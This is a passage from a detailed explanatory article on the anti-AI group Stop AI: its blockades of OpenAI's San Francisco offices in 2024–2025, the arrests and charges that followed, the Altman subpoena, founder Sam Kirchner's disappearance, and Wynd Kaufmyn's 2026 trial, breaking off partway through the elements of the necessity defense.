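# Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, 2024–2025, and the arrests and trial that followed

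## Who Stop AI are and why they planned to block OpenAI's doors

Between September 2024 and February 2025, a handful of people repeatedly blocked a road and the entrances at the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Police arrested several of them, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail in August 2026. Democracy Now!, an American news program, introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI.

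Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. Its members practice civil disobedience, which means breaking a law openly and without violence for a political or moral purpose, and accepting the legal consequences. They also hoped to win in court with the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

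### The group and its demand

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. *Inside the AI resistance*, Morgan's (2026) magazine profile of the movement, reports that they had met through PauseAI, a larger protest group, and that Reichstadter moved to San Francisco that year. Kirchner already ran a campaign called No AGI, which began as an informal hashtag, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025). In 2022, Reichstadter held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of Miami-Dade County's mayor, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

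Kaufmyn joined later, after meeting the two founders at a pro-Palestinian protest. She had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, according to KQED, the local public broadcaster. She started going to meetings and by early 2026 sat on the group's leadership council. Her reasons were broader than the founders'. She told Morgan that the AI problem exists because "we have corporations running the world".

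Neither founder still leads the group. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in November 2025, but accounts of Reichstadter's departure differ. According to Morgan, he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, whereas Stop AI announced in April 2026 that it had removed both men the year before (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, the local news site Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

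No source gives a membership figure for Stop AI. In December 2025, KQED described it as mostly a small group of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Gazetteer SF, the only news outlet at the press conference before the trial, counted about 20 members there.

In a Proposal that it wrote or updated after the first blockades, Stop AI asks governments to shut down and destroy every general-purpose AI model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It also wants governments to disband the companies that build such models, track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A new federal agency would oversee these measures, and its staff would have to believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

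The Proposal also contains a technical error that changes what the group is asking for. Stop AI first sets a limit of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) for training a neural network, roughly its estimate for GPT-4. It then proposes lowering the limit to 10¹², which it compares to the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's power was measured in operations per second, while a training limit applies to the total number of operations. An ordinary graphics chip performs 10¹² operations in about a second. Taken literally, the lower limit would outlaw nearly every neural network in use, although the group says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI and hopes to allow specialized tools.

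### The break with PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to seek a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and Kirchner's No AGI protested together outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of people came, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy the month before, and the protesters wanted it to drop the Pentagon as a client.

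The two organizers already had different goals. Elmore asked for an indefinite global pause "until it's safe". Kirchner told VentureBeat that nobody should build AGI, even if it were safe, partly because people would lose the meaning they find in work.

They split, though, over whether to break the law. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because the two men were pushing for civil disobedience. PauseAI US said in a public statement in November 2025 that Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI because its leaders had refused to let them take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US issued the statement just after an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff, when it had strong reason to stress its distance from Kirchner. But Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, gives a similar account, in which the founders bonded over tactics that PauseAI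 does not allow.

Anyone who signs PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* takes responsibility for obeying all applicable laws and agrees to cooperate with the police. At PauseAI's American protests, organizers vet the signs and a volunteer makes sure that nobody obstructs the sidewalk.

Stop AI modeled itself chiefly on Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups whose members block roads and buildings. Its Proposal says Just Stop Oil ended new British oil and gas licenses with the active support of far less than 1% of the population. That is generous to Just Stop Oil, since the Labour Party had promised to end new licenses in its manifesto before it won the 2024 election. Stop AI aims to get 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, into active peaceful protest. That threshold comes from research on how civil resistance movements bring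 down governments.

### The plan of October 2024

Stop AI announced its plan in a press release in October 2024. One of its organizers, Remmelt Ellen, then posted the text online with his own comments, which often disagree with it. Ellen (2024), in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, lays out these steps:

1. At noon on 21 October, members sit down in front of the gate of OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street and let the police arrest them.
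2. After their release they go back and block the gate again.
3. They keep doing so until a court holds them in custody to await trial.
4. At trial they plead necessity.
5. If they win, they go on blocking OpenAI, and perhaps other AI offices and data centers too.

Stop AI had already blocked a road outside one OpenAI office and the entrance of another in September, according to the group's later notice of a court date. Ellen wrote that the police were then arresting people and letting them go. He stressed that the group would refuse to work with anyone who had violence in mind.

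The organizers differed on how a sit-in would stop AI. Stop AI's press release said that a small group could "very easily" halt AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. Ellen thought that a few people could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, but that stopping development would take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labor, uses and hardware that AI depends on. The press release also cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligent AI. Ellen doubted that this meant much yet, because answering a survey doesn't commit people to anything.

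Pleading necessity is in some tension with civil disobedience, because a protester who accepts the legal consequences expects to be punished but then argues in court that there is nothing to punish. Stop AI could accept either verdict, since even a conviction would follow a public trial. Before her trial, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF, "I'm willing to accept the consequences," and added that she was focused on getting the message out.

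### The claim of 99%

Stop AI argues that nobody should build something smarter than people, because nobody can show by experiment that it will stay safe forever. Speaking to KQED outside OpenAI in February 2025, Kirchner compared the danger to what humans have done to less intelligent species. No technology comes with a proof of permanent safety, so the argument only works if the possible harm is so large and final that the usual standard of evidence no longer applies, as Stop AI believes it is.

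In the press release the group went further and put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, on the ground that nobody can prove the opposite. This doesn't follow. A missing proof of safety leaves the probability open; it does not push it toward one. Ellen called the step "a reasoning leap", but he believed the number and defended it by a different route:

- Complex machinery that modifies itself and interacts with the world will sometimes fail in ways its designers did not foresee.
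- No control system can detect and correct all of those failures, so over a long enough period the chance of a fatal one keeps growing.
- Artificial hardware tolerates, and its production needs, conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures. The components that best maintain and reproduce themselves will spread, and will push the environment toward those conditions whatever goals the system started with.

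The second step is the easiest to put in numbers. If the chance of a fatal failure were a constant 1% a year, the total would pass 99% after about 460 years. This result depends on the rate staying constant, which readers disputed. One pointed to semiconductor factories, where failures do not build up to a catastrophe because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Another argued that a capable AI would work to lower its own failure rate, and could divide itself into several agents so that the others could contain any one that went wrong. Ellen answered that a system cannot correct effects it cannot predict, and that such agents would not fail independently, since one could hijack another. He did not estimate the yearly rate, and without an estimate it is hard to see how the argument shows that a fatal failure is 99% likely rather than merely possible.

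It also fits badly with the planned necessity defense, which requires an imminent harm. Ellen was talking about the very long run, and said that the press release's suggestion of AGI within the year made "no sense". He seems to have seen this problem, because he wanted the defendants to testify about extinction and also about harms already under way, including disinformation, deepfakes, energy use, and OpenAI's exploitation of other people's texts and images. Kaufmyn later made a claim that fits the defense better, telling reporters in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

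Stop AI's press release also wrongly said that AI experts put the chance of extinction at 14–30%. A reader objected that the median answer in the larger of the two surveys behind that range was 5%. Ellen checked and admitted that the range wrongly combined the larger survey's mean, 14.4%, with a 30% median from a smaller survey with a self-selected sample. The larger survey had asked about both extinction and "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

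### Objections to the plan

The most damaging legal criticism came from a former appellate law clerk who replied to Ellen online. An acquittal in a trial court generally sets no precedent, so it would not bind the judge in the next case. The prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, and defendants generally cannot appeal a judgment in their own favor, so a win would never reach a court that could make a binding rule. At best, the clerk thought, prosecutors might see the result and decide not to bring a similar case. Ellen called this insightful and said he had doubted that one verdict would give the group a free pass. The fifth step of the plan therefore depends on prosecutors' discretion.

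The clerk added that even a binding precedent would not stop the police from carrying protesters away, and that many places let an owner use reasonable force against trespassers. Ellen was not troubled by the prospect of being moved by police, which he saw as part of the process. He believed that people sitting at the Florida Street gate would not be trespassing because it opened onto a public sidewalk, though he conceded that data centers would be different.

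OpenAI could also sue the protesters for damages, which Ellen had not thought of. He was unsure whether to treat a lawsuit as a serious personal risk for the organizers or as a chance to make the case against OpenAI in public.

Other readers objected to the strategy. One complained that it needed a series of events to go the group's way and came with no estimate of costs and benefits. Ellen agreed that the group should not depend on a fixed sequence, but said he preferred tactics with a record in the civil rights and climate movements to "fragile cost-effectiveness estimates". Another reader thought that barricades would make the cause look unintelligent and put off everyone in Silicon Valley. A commenter replied with a summary of the views of Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion. Hallam argues that people can dislike a protest and still come to support its cause, and that disruption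 attracts the few who are willing to take risks themselves. He thinks the authorities must then either ignore a growing movement or overreact to it. It is doubtful that this works for a group of about 20, since a company or a police force can ignore 20 people for a long time.

The complaint that mattered most for recruiting was about the 99% figure. A sympathetic reader asked Ellen not to tie Stop AI to it, because even natural supporters in PauseAI would first have to disown the number. Others said that anyone who checked would find that only a fringe of experts agreed with it and would dismiss the group. Ellen accepted much of the criticism of the press release's style and promised to write more carefully, but he stood by the claim. He asked his critics to find the flaw in his argument instead of judging the claim by who believed it.

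In a later protest notice, Stop AI gave sources for its figures: 19% from a survey of AI researchers, 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Members did not cite these figures consistently, and by December 2025 KQED found that they often cited Hinton for 20%. Two months later, Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group was talking more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. "We don't want the message to be all doom," she said.

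## The blockades and arrests, September 2024 to February 2025

Stop AI started blocking OpenAI a month before it announced that it would. Its notice inviting supporters to a trial set for 6 January 2025 listed three actions for which Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges: blocking a road on 12 September 2024, and blocking an office entrance on 24 September and again on 21 October. Stop AI held a fourth blockade on 22 February 2025. No source gives both a date and a place for any other blockade.

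The February blockade is by far the best documented. A KQED reporter photographed it, and Golden Gate Xpress, the student newspaper of San Francisco State University, described the arrests in *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*.

| Date | Place | What members blocked | People | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 September 2024 | 1515 Third Street, Mission Bay | Road in front of the office | Kirchner and Reichstadter charged; total unknown | Unknown | Stop AI |
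| Tuesday 24 September 2024 | 575 Florida Street, Mission District | Entrance; method unknown | Kirchner and Reichstadter charged; total unknown | Unknown | Stop AI |
| Monday 21 October 2024 | 575 Florida Street, Mission District | Entrance; planned as a sit-in at the gate | Kirchner and Reichstadter charged; total unknown | Unknown | Stop AI |
| Saturday 22 February 2025 | 1455 Third Street, Mission Bay | Front doors, with a chain, a padlock and a sit-in | About 35 at the rally, five of them at the doors | Three reported, possibly four | Golden Gate Xpress, KQED, Transformer |

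Florida Street is in the Mission District, while OpenAI's Third Street offices are more than a mile to the east in Mission Bay, near the Chase Center basketball arena. The two Third Street actions were the September road blockade outside number 1515 and the February rally at number 1455.

### September and October 2024

Stop AI's notice is the only known source for the two September actions, and it contains little beyond the dates and addresses. Nobody has reported how many people blocked the road on 12 September, for how long, or what the police did. The notice also describes the two defendants' actions together, so it is unclear whether both men took part every time.

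Ellen's October remark about arrests and releases suggests that police arrested someone in September. Gazetteer SF later reported that several members had been arrested for nonviolent protest since 2024, but no source links an arrest to either September date.

Ellen posted the plan for the October action on 14 October, a week ahead, which gave OpenAI and the police time to prepare, though it is unknown whether they did. The trial notice confirms that members blocked the entrance on the announced day, and the charges against Kirchner and Reichstadter show that the authorities identified them. There is no public count of the people at the gate or of arrests, and no statement from OpenAI.

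Reichstadter told KQED in 2025 that the group had blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February", which leaves out the entrance blockade of 24 September. He may have been thinking of the campaign that Stop AI announced in October. The trial notice is better evidence, because the group wrote it within about four months of the events and listed the specific dates at issue in the trial of two members.

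### Four months without a recorded blockade

Under the October plan, members were to keep returning to the Florida Street gate until a court jailed them, but there is no record that they went back after 21 October. The only recorded protest against OpenAI between then and late February was lawful. Stop AI invited people to 1455 Third Street on the afternoon of Friday 10 January 2025, four days after the scheduled trial date, and promised not to block a road or an entrance, writing, "We just plan to hold signs."

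Two of Stop AI's later statements mention repeated blockades, but both fit the three entrance blockades in the table and are not evidence of any others. In November 2025 the group wrote on X that its members would stand trial for blocking OpenAI's front door "on multiple occasions" (Simon and Council, 2025, *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*). In an invitation to a press conference that month, it described three members as facing charges for "repeatedly blockading the doors". The sources connect Kaufmyn, the third defendant, only with the February blockade, so "repeatedly" overstates her documented involvement.

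Kirchner and Reichstadter were both free on 22 February, although they already faced charges over the 2024 actions. The courts had not yet responded as predicted in the plan.

### The rally of 22 February 2025

Stop AI advertised the February event as a "legal protest" at 1455 Third Street, from 2 to 4 pm on a Saturday. This time the invitation did not promise that members would keep from blocking the doors. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that the group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of them. Someone who had read only the invitation could have expected only signs and speeches.

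Golden Gate Xpress counted about 35 protesters. The event page lists 75 people as having gone, but that probably reflects online sign-ups, so the newspaper's estimate is safer. Even so, the turnout was large for the group, as the page for the January protest lists only 18 people.

Many of them had come because of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. In October 2024 *The New York Times* published an article in which Balaji accused the company of breaking copyright law, and he died in his San Francisco apartment the following month. The county medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. His parents reject that finding, and KTVU reported that they were suing the city and county. OpenAI had expressed condolences and offered to help the police.

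In its invitation, Stop AI stated as fact that somebody had killed Balaji. It demanded a full FBI investigation and federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Its main evidence was that the police had decided on suicide within 40 minutes of arriving, and that a private investigator hired by the parents thought the examination of the scene "inadequate, incomplete and unscientific". At the rally, Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, told Golden Gate Xpress that the police had not considered all three entrances to the building, and that nobody had explained the alcohol and drugs in her son's body. These are reasons to want a more thorough inquiry, but they don't show that anyone killed him. Kirchner was more careful and said only that the death might not have been a suicide.

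The invitation also repeated the group's usual demands and quoted a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Kaufmyn later cited the remark as one of her reasons for blocking the doors.

Some people in the crowd did not share the group's certainty about extinction. Kathy Burek, a part-time instructor at City College of San Francisco, told the student newspaper that she worried about "possible misuse or misdirection" of AI and about losing control of it. Jennifer Keith, a graphic designer, thought that big technology companies were trying to destroy people's way of life.

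### The chain and the sit-in

Kirchner announced the blockade through a bullhorn. "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company," he said, and he invited anyone who agreed with him to join in. Reichstadter argued that OpenAI was not a legitimate business and that people had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, roughly the defense the group hoped to use in court. KQED reported that he then put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it.

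Prosecutors gave their version 16 months later in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), a press release about Kaufmyn's trial. It matches KQED's account on the main points and adds that the lock was "a large Master Lock". But the headline and opening sentence suggest that Kaufmyn chained the doors herself. In the summary of the trial evidence further down, "the protesters" placed the chain, and Kaufmyn was among those who sat in front of it. KQED's account, from a reporter who was there, settles who handled the chain.

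Golden Gate Xpress counted five people outside the entrance, one fewer than the minimum the group had promised. Others chanted, "When whistleblowers die, resistance is justified."

OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters' removal. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Those at the entrance wanted to keep the doors shut, which they could not do from the sidewalk, and they refused to move.

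The few feet also mattered legally, because the protesters on Third Street could not argue that they were on a public sidewalk, as Ellen had about the Florida Street gate. They had left the sidewalk to reach the doors, and the police had told them so.

Captain Sean Perdomo of the San Francisco police told Golden Gate Xpress that officers warned the group about misdemeanor trespassing charges, which the newspaper said could bring up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. The officers then arrested people one at a time and ordered the other protesters and the reporters to stand back. Derek Allen, one of those arrested, kept talking as officers walked him to a police van, saying that AI would destroy humanity within a few years and that he wanted people to know they could do "exactly what I'm doing right now". After the third arrest, officers cut the lock and chain with bolt cutters. No account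 of the afternoon mentions violence by either side.

The 911 call is OpenAI's only documented response that day. The company had not commented on the protest when KTVU published its report.

### How many people the police arrested

The District Attorney's office wrote that the police "cited" the protesters, but most news reports say officers arrested them. Both are probably right, because California police usually release a person arrested for a misdemeanor with a citation, a written order to appear in court. Golden Gate Xpress saw the arrests, and prosecutors described the citations that followed. KQED wrote that Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and others were "detained". No source says whether any of them spent time in jail that weekend.

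The number is harder to settle. KTVU, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported three arrests, and so did Simon and Council and Transformer. But four names appear across the sources:

- Reichstadter, according to Transformer.
- Kaufmyn, whose arrest Gazetteer SF dated to 22 February in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.
- Allen, according to Golden Gate Xpress.
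- Kirchner, whose "February arrest for blocking doors" comes up in a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted in the forum post *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*.

Three is the best-supported number of arrests. The simplest explanation is that the police arrested the first three people and *The Atlantic* was wrong about Kirchner's arrest, perhaps confusing it with one from 2024. There may also have been a fourth arrest. Golden Gate Xpress wrote that three of the five people at the entrance had been arrested when the bolt cutters came out, but did not report what happened to the other two. If Kirchner was one of those two, an early count of three would not have included him.

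Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were awaiting trial together at the end of 2025. Allen was not among them, and none of the coverage reports what became of any case against Allen.

### How much work the blockades stopped

Stop AI said that all its actions were meant to slow OpenAI down. The most direct claim about employees is in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, Levy's short November 2025 report for the local radio station KALW. Levy wrote that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors "last year" to try to stop employees from going to work.

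This does not match any documented blockade. The chain was used in February 2025, not 2024, and it went around the door handles, not anyone's body. Levy seems to have merged the 2024 actions with the later one. The report also describes only what the members were trying to do, and gives no example of an employee who could not get in.

On 22 February there were probably few employees to keep out. KQED reported that OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, and the company may not have fully moved into its new Mission Bay headquarters, since the mayor spoke at the opening 16 days later. Guards or a few employees may still have been there, and someone acting for OpenAI called 911. But no source identifies a worker who was turned away or any work that the company lost.

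KQED reported, however, that all three defendants "readily admit" having prevented business operations, as the charges alleged. Their admission is weak evidence of disruption, because they had reasons to make it even if it was false. Defendants who argue necessity start by conceding the act, and a group that wants to stop AI has little interest in telling a jury that it blocked an empty building. The jury did convict Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, although her lawyer said the judge dismissed that count over First Amendment issues.

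Stop AI chose a Saturday, when supporters with jobs could come. This brought a bigger crowd than in January and several news outlets, but it also meant that hardly anyone needed to use the door the protesters blocked.

The three blockades of 2024 were more likely to interrupt work because they all fell on weekdays. How much work they interrupted is unknown, since nobody has published how long they lasted, whether employees at 575 Florida Street could use another entrance, or whether the blocked road outside 1515 Third Street was anyone's only way in.

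## Charges, a subpoena and a new arrest, March to December 2025

By March 2025 Kirchner and Reichstadter were awaiting trial over the 2024 blockades, and police had just cited several people for the February blockade. No jury heard any of these cases in 2025. By the end of the year, Kirchner had disappeared and Reichstadter had gone to jail over a new protest.

### The charges

The only full list of charges concerns Kaufmyn and the February blockade. The San Francisco District Attorney named four misdemeanors, which in California are lesser crimes usually punishable by no more than a year in county jail:

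- Interfering with a business by obstructing its staff or customers, then refusing to leave when asked (Penal Code section 602.1(a)).
- Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k)).
- Unlawful assembly, which includes two or more people gathering to do something illegal (section 407).
- Refusing to disperse after a warning (section 409). Prosecutors described this as a refusal "at a riot", but the section also covers unlawful assemblies, and no account of the day describes a riot.

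The first and last counts require that the person stayed after being told to leave, so the officers' offer to let the protesters move to the sidewalk gave prosecutors part of their case.

Nobody has published the exact counts against Kirchner and Reichstadter, which KQED summarized as trespassing and other charges. Their charges covered more actions than Kaufmyn's. In a November 2025 post quoted by Simon and Council, Stop AI wrote that the coming trial would deal with blocking OpenAI's door and "blocking the road in front of their office". The only recorded road blockade took place on 12 September 2024, so the 2024 charges were apparently still pending and due to be tried with the February ones.

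Derek Allen was a fourth defendant for a time. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the group, lists him with the other three for a jury trial in October 2025. KQED named only three defendants in December, and no source explains what happened to Allen's case.

According to Weiss-Blatt's article, the student newspaper documented three people in the police van in February: Allen, Reichstadter and Jacob Freeman, whom no other source names. Kaufmyn is not among them, although prosecutors say the police cited her too. The police therefore probably arrested or cited at least four people, and the usual figure of three may count only those in the van.

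### Why the trial kept moving

The sources give four dates for a trial:

- 6 January 2025, for Kirchner and Reichstadter. Stop AI warned supporters beforehand that the court would probably postpone it to late January.
- 20 October 2025, for all four defendants, according to Techdirt.
- 5 December 2025, a date set at a hearing on 21 November, according to Levy.
- 29 January 2026, the new date that KQED reported on 5 December.

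Weiss-Blatt wrote that the two founders "went on trial" in January and called 20 October the first day of the jury trial. She seems to have assumed that the trial went ahead on the listed dates. KQED reported in December that all three remaining defendants were still awaiting trial, and Gazetteer SF later called Kaufmyn the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Levy's headline also announced that the trial had begun on 21 November, but the article below it reported that the court had postponed the trial.

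No source gives the court's reasons for any of the postponements. The February arrests may explain part of the delay, since they added charges and defendants to the case. By late November, one defendant was missing and a dispute over a witness was unresolved. Police then arrested another defendant on the eve of the December date.

The defendants wanted a trial. They admitted blocking the doors and told KQED that they were going to court to draw attention to their cause, not to prove their innocence. In an October 2024 podcast interview, which Weiss-Blatt downloaded before the host deleted it, Kirchner had said, "What I want to do is get on the news." He added that a criminal record would hardly matter if everyone was about to die.

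The group kept protesting outside OpenAI. Its event page listed protests there in April, May, July and October 2025, and no source reports a blockade at any of them.

### The subpoena for Sam Altman

The case drew national attention on 3 November 2025. Altman had just sat down on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco with Steve Kerr, head coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, when a man in the second row jumped onto the stage. He held out a paper and said he had a subpoena, a legal order to give evidence, for Altman. According to Simon and Council, reporters for the news site SFGATE who were in the audience, the host, Manny Yekutiel, took the paper and passed it over Altman's shoulder to a security officer. The audience booed as guards led the man away.

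Stop AI announced overnight that "our public defender" had served the subpoena, but the man was an investigator for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. The office confirmed his role the next day and said its investigators had tried several times to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Altman never touched the paper, but under the California courts' guidance, service counts even when the recipient refuses to take the documents.

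The Public Defender's Office said only that Altman was a potential witness in a pending criminal case. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman was to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Kaufmyn later told Gazetteer SF that Altman's testimony was meant to support the necessity defense.

The necessity defense was the only plausible use for Altman's testimony. Nobody has suggested that he saw any of the blockades, and the defendants did not dispute what they had done. His testimony was relevant only if the judge let the jury consider necessity, and California judges do that only when there is enough evidence to support it. This was circular, because the defense wanted Altman's testimony to supply that evidence. His public remarks about the dangers of AI might have helped show that the defendants' fear was reasonable, but they would have done much less to show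 that the harm was imminent or that blocking a door was the only way left to prevent it.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria E. Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. Gazetteer SF reported that the subpoena was quashed in December, but did not say who made the decision or why.

Members of Stop AI blamed Kirchner, telling SFGATE that the subpoena had been voided because he missed a court date at which it was to be discussed, according to extracts from SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. The only hearing he is known to have missed was on 21 November, but Evangelista left the question of the subpoena open that day.

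A public defender's office normally represents only one of several co-defendants, to avoid conflicts of interest. The two accounts could both be true if its client here was Kirchner, since the subpoena may have lapsed because his part of the case could not go ahead without him. This is a guess, as no source identifies the office's client. Matthew Hall, who led Stop AI at the time and also goes by Yakko, called the loss of the subpoena "definitely a heavy blow".

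### Kirchner's disappearance and the lockdown of 21 November

Kirchner broke with the group a few days before the hearing. Under Hall, whom members had elected that fall, Stop AI was starting to talk about more than extinction. Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, walked out of a planning meeting, then returned and asked for access to the group's money. When he did not get it, he allegedly hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

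Stop AI said that Kirchner accepted responsibility later that day and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Members also called the police about what he might do, but the call led to nothing, according to the *Atlantic* passages in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. The group was last in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November.

The public accounts of the next day fit together roughly as follows:

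1. Kirchner wrote on social media that he was no longer part of Stop AI.
2. At 8 am the group held a press conference on the courthouse steps. The invitation had promised all three defendants, but only Kaufmyn and Reichstadter spoke.
3. Kirchner did not appear at the hearing, and Evangelista issued a bench warrant, a judge's order for his arrest.
4. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. They alerted the police again and warned the major AI companies.
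5. Shortly before 11 am, a 911 caller reported that a man was making threats and meant to hurt people at an address near OpenAI's Mission Bay offices. In a police radio recording, the suspect is named and is said to have possibly bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites.
6. That afternoon OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside.

The order of the morning's events is uncertain. *The Atlantic* places the visit to Kirchner's home after the missed hearing, but Stop AI said only that the visit took place that morning.

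The details of the 911 call and OpenAI's response come from the technology magazine WIRED, which saw the company's internal messages. One message said that Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been at its San Francisco offices before. OpenAI circulated three photographs of him and told employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

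It is unclear whether Kirchner threatened anyone directly. According to the *San Francisco Standard*, as quoted by Techdirt, people who called the police that day said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". In December the newspaper reported that the police were still looking for him and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and Morgan traces the lockdown to a precautionary call by one of its members. If Morgan is right, the group's own fears may have started the alarm. But the callers reportedly described a much more specific danger, and nobody has publicly identified them or explained how they knew. No source confirms that Kirchner had a weapon or reports charges over the alleged threat or assault. The bench warrant was for missing court in the blockade case.

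Stop AI named him in a public statement on 22 November. The group said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to funds, and that his behavior and his statements renouncing nonviolence made the victim fear he might get a weapon to use against AI developers. It had expelled him and disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". It also said it cared about him and asked him to let members know he was safe. The statement ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found that ending inappropriate so soon after hundreds of people had feared an attack.

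Hall then spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys. He told SFGATE he worried that Kirchner might turn to violence or come to harm. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner, and Kaufmyn used the group's livestream to ask him to get in touch. In July 2026 the Israeli news site ynet published Kahan's *A leader of the AI resistance movement has vanished and activists are preparing for war*, which still described the disappearance of a leading anti-AI activist as a mystery. No report says that anyone has found Kirchner.

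### Reichstadter's arrest on 4 December

Reichstadter announced on X on 3 December that he would keep protesting against OpenAI. The police arrested him outside its headquarters the next day and booked him into San Francisco County Jail that evening. KQED reported that he had allegedly violated a stay-away order that a judge had imposed after an earlier arrest with Stop AI.

No source describes what Reichstadter did outside the building, and he may not have blocked anything. Under a stay-away order, being in the wrong place can be an offense, even at a protest that would be legal for anyone else. KQED wrote that the order barred him from OpenAI's "premises". Nobody has published the order's wording, so it is unclear whether that included the public sidewalk.

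On Friday 5 December, the day his trial had been due to start, he was still in jail with no option of release on bond. This is the first recorded case of a court jailing a member of the campaign before trial. The October 2024 plan had relied on this happening much sooner.

It is unknown how long he stayed in jail, why he got out, or whether prosecutors charged him over the alleged violation. In February 2026, Morgan described him as awaiting trial and recruiting for the cause, which suggests that he was free by then. Gazetteer SF photographed him with Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall when her trial opened, which confirms that he was free at that point.

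It is also unclear whether he was still a member of Stop AI when the police arrested him. KQED called him a member, but Morgan dates his departure to August. The group's invitation to the November press conference listed him among the "Stop AI defendants", and Gazetteer SF called him "currently affiliated" after he spoke at its event in 2026. Levy's report also describes his 30-day hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic, which began on 1 September, as one of Stop AI's actions.

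Reichstadter most likely lost any formal role in August 2025 but kept appearing with the group because he and Kaufmyn were defendants in the same case and shared a cause. It is less clear whether he resigned or the group removed him. Morgan wrote that he left, but she had interviewed Reichstadter, who had reason to prefer that version. Goldman reported Stop AI's statement that it had removed him. The group made that statement just days after an attempted firebombing of Altman's home, when it was under pressure to show that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

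## The trial and jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn, 2026

Kaufmyn was the only defendant when the blockade case reached a jury in 2026. The court had planned to try her with Kirchner and Reichstadter on 29 January, but Kirchner was missing and a judge had ordered his arrest. Reichstadter spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before she was due in court.

Nobody has publicly explained why the court did not try him with her. The most likely reason is that his case was more complicated, since it also involved the 2024 blockades and an alleged breach of a stay-away order, while Kaufmyn's charges concerned a single afternoon. When Gazetteer SF reported her sentence, she was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco, so neither man's case had gone to trial by then. No verdict, plea or dismissal has been reported for either man since.

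### California's test for necessity

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Judges explain the defense to juries with a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Kaufmyn had to prove six things:

1. There was an emergency, and she acted to prevent significant bodily harm or another significant evil.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
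3. Her actions were not more dangerous than the harm she was trying to avoid.
4. She really believed that she had to act as she did to prevent the harm.
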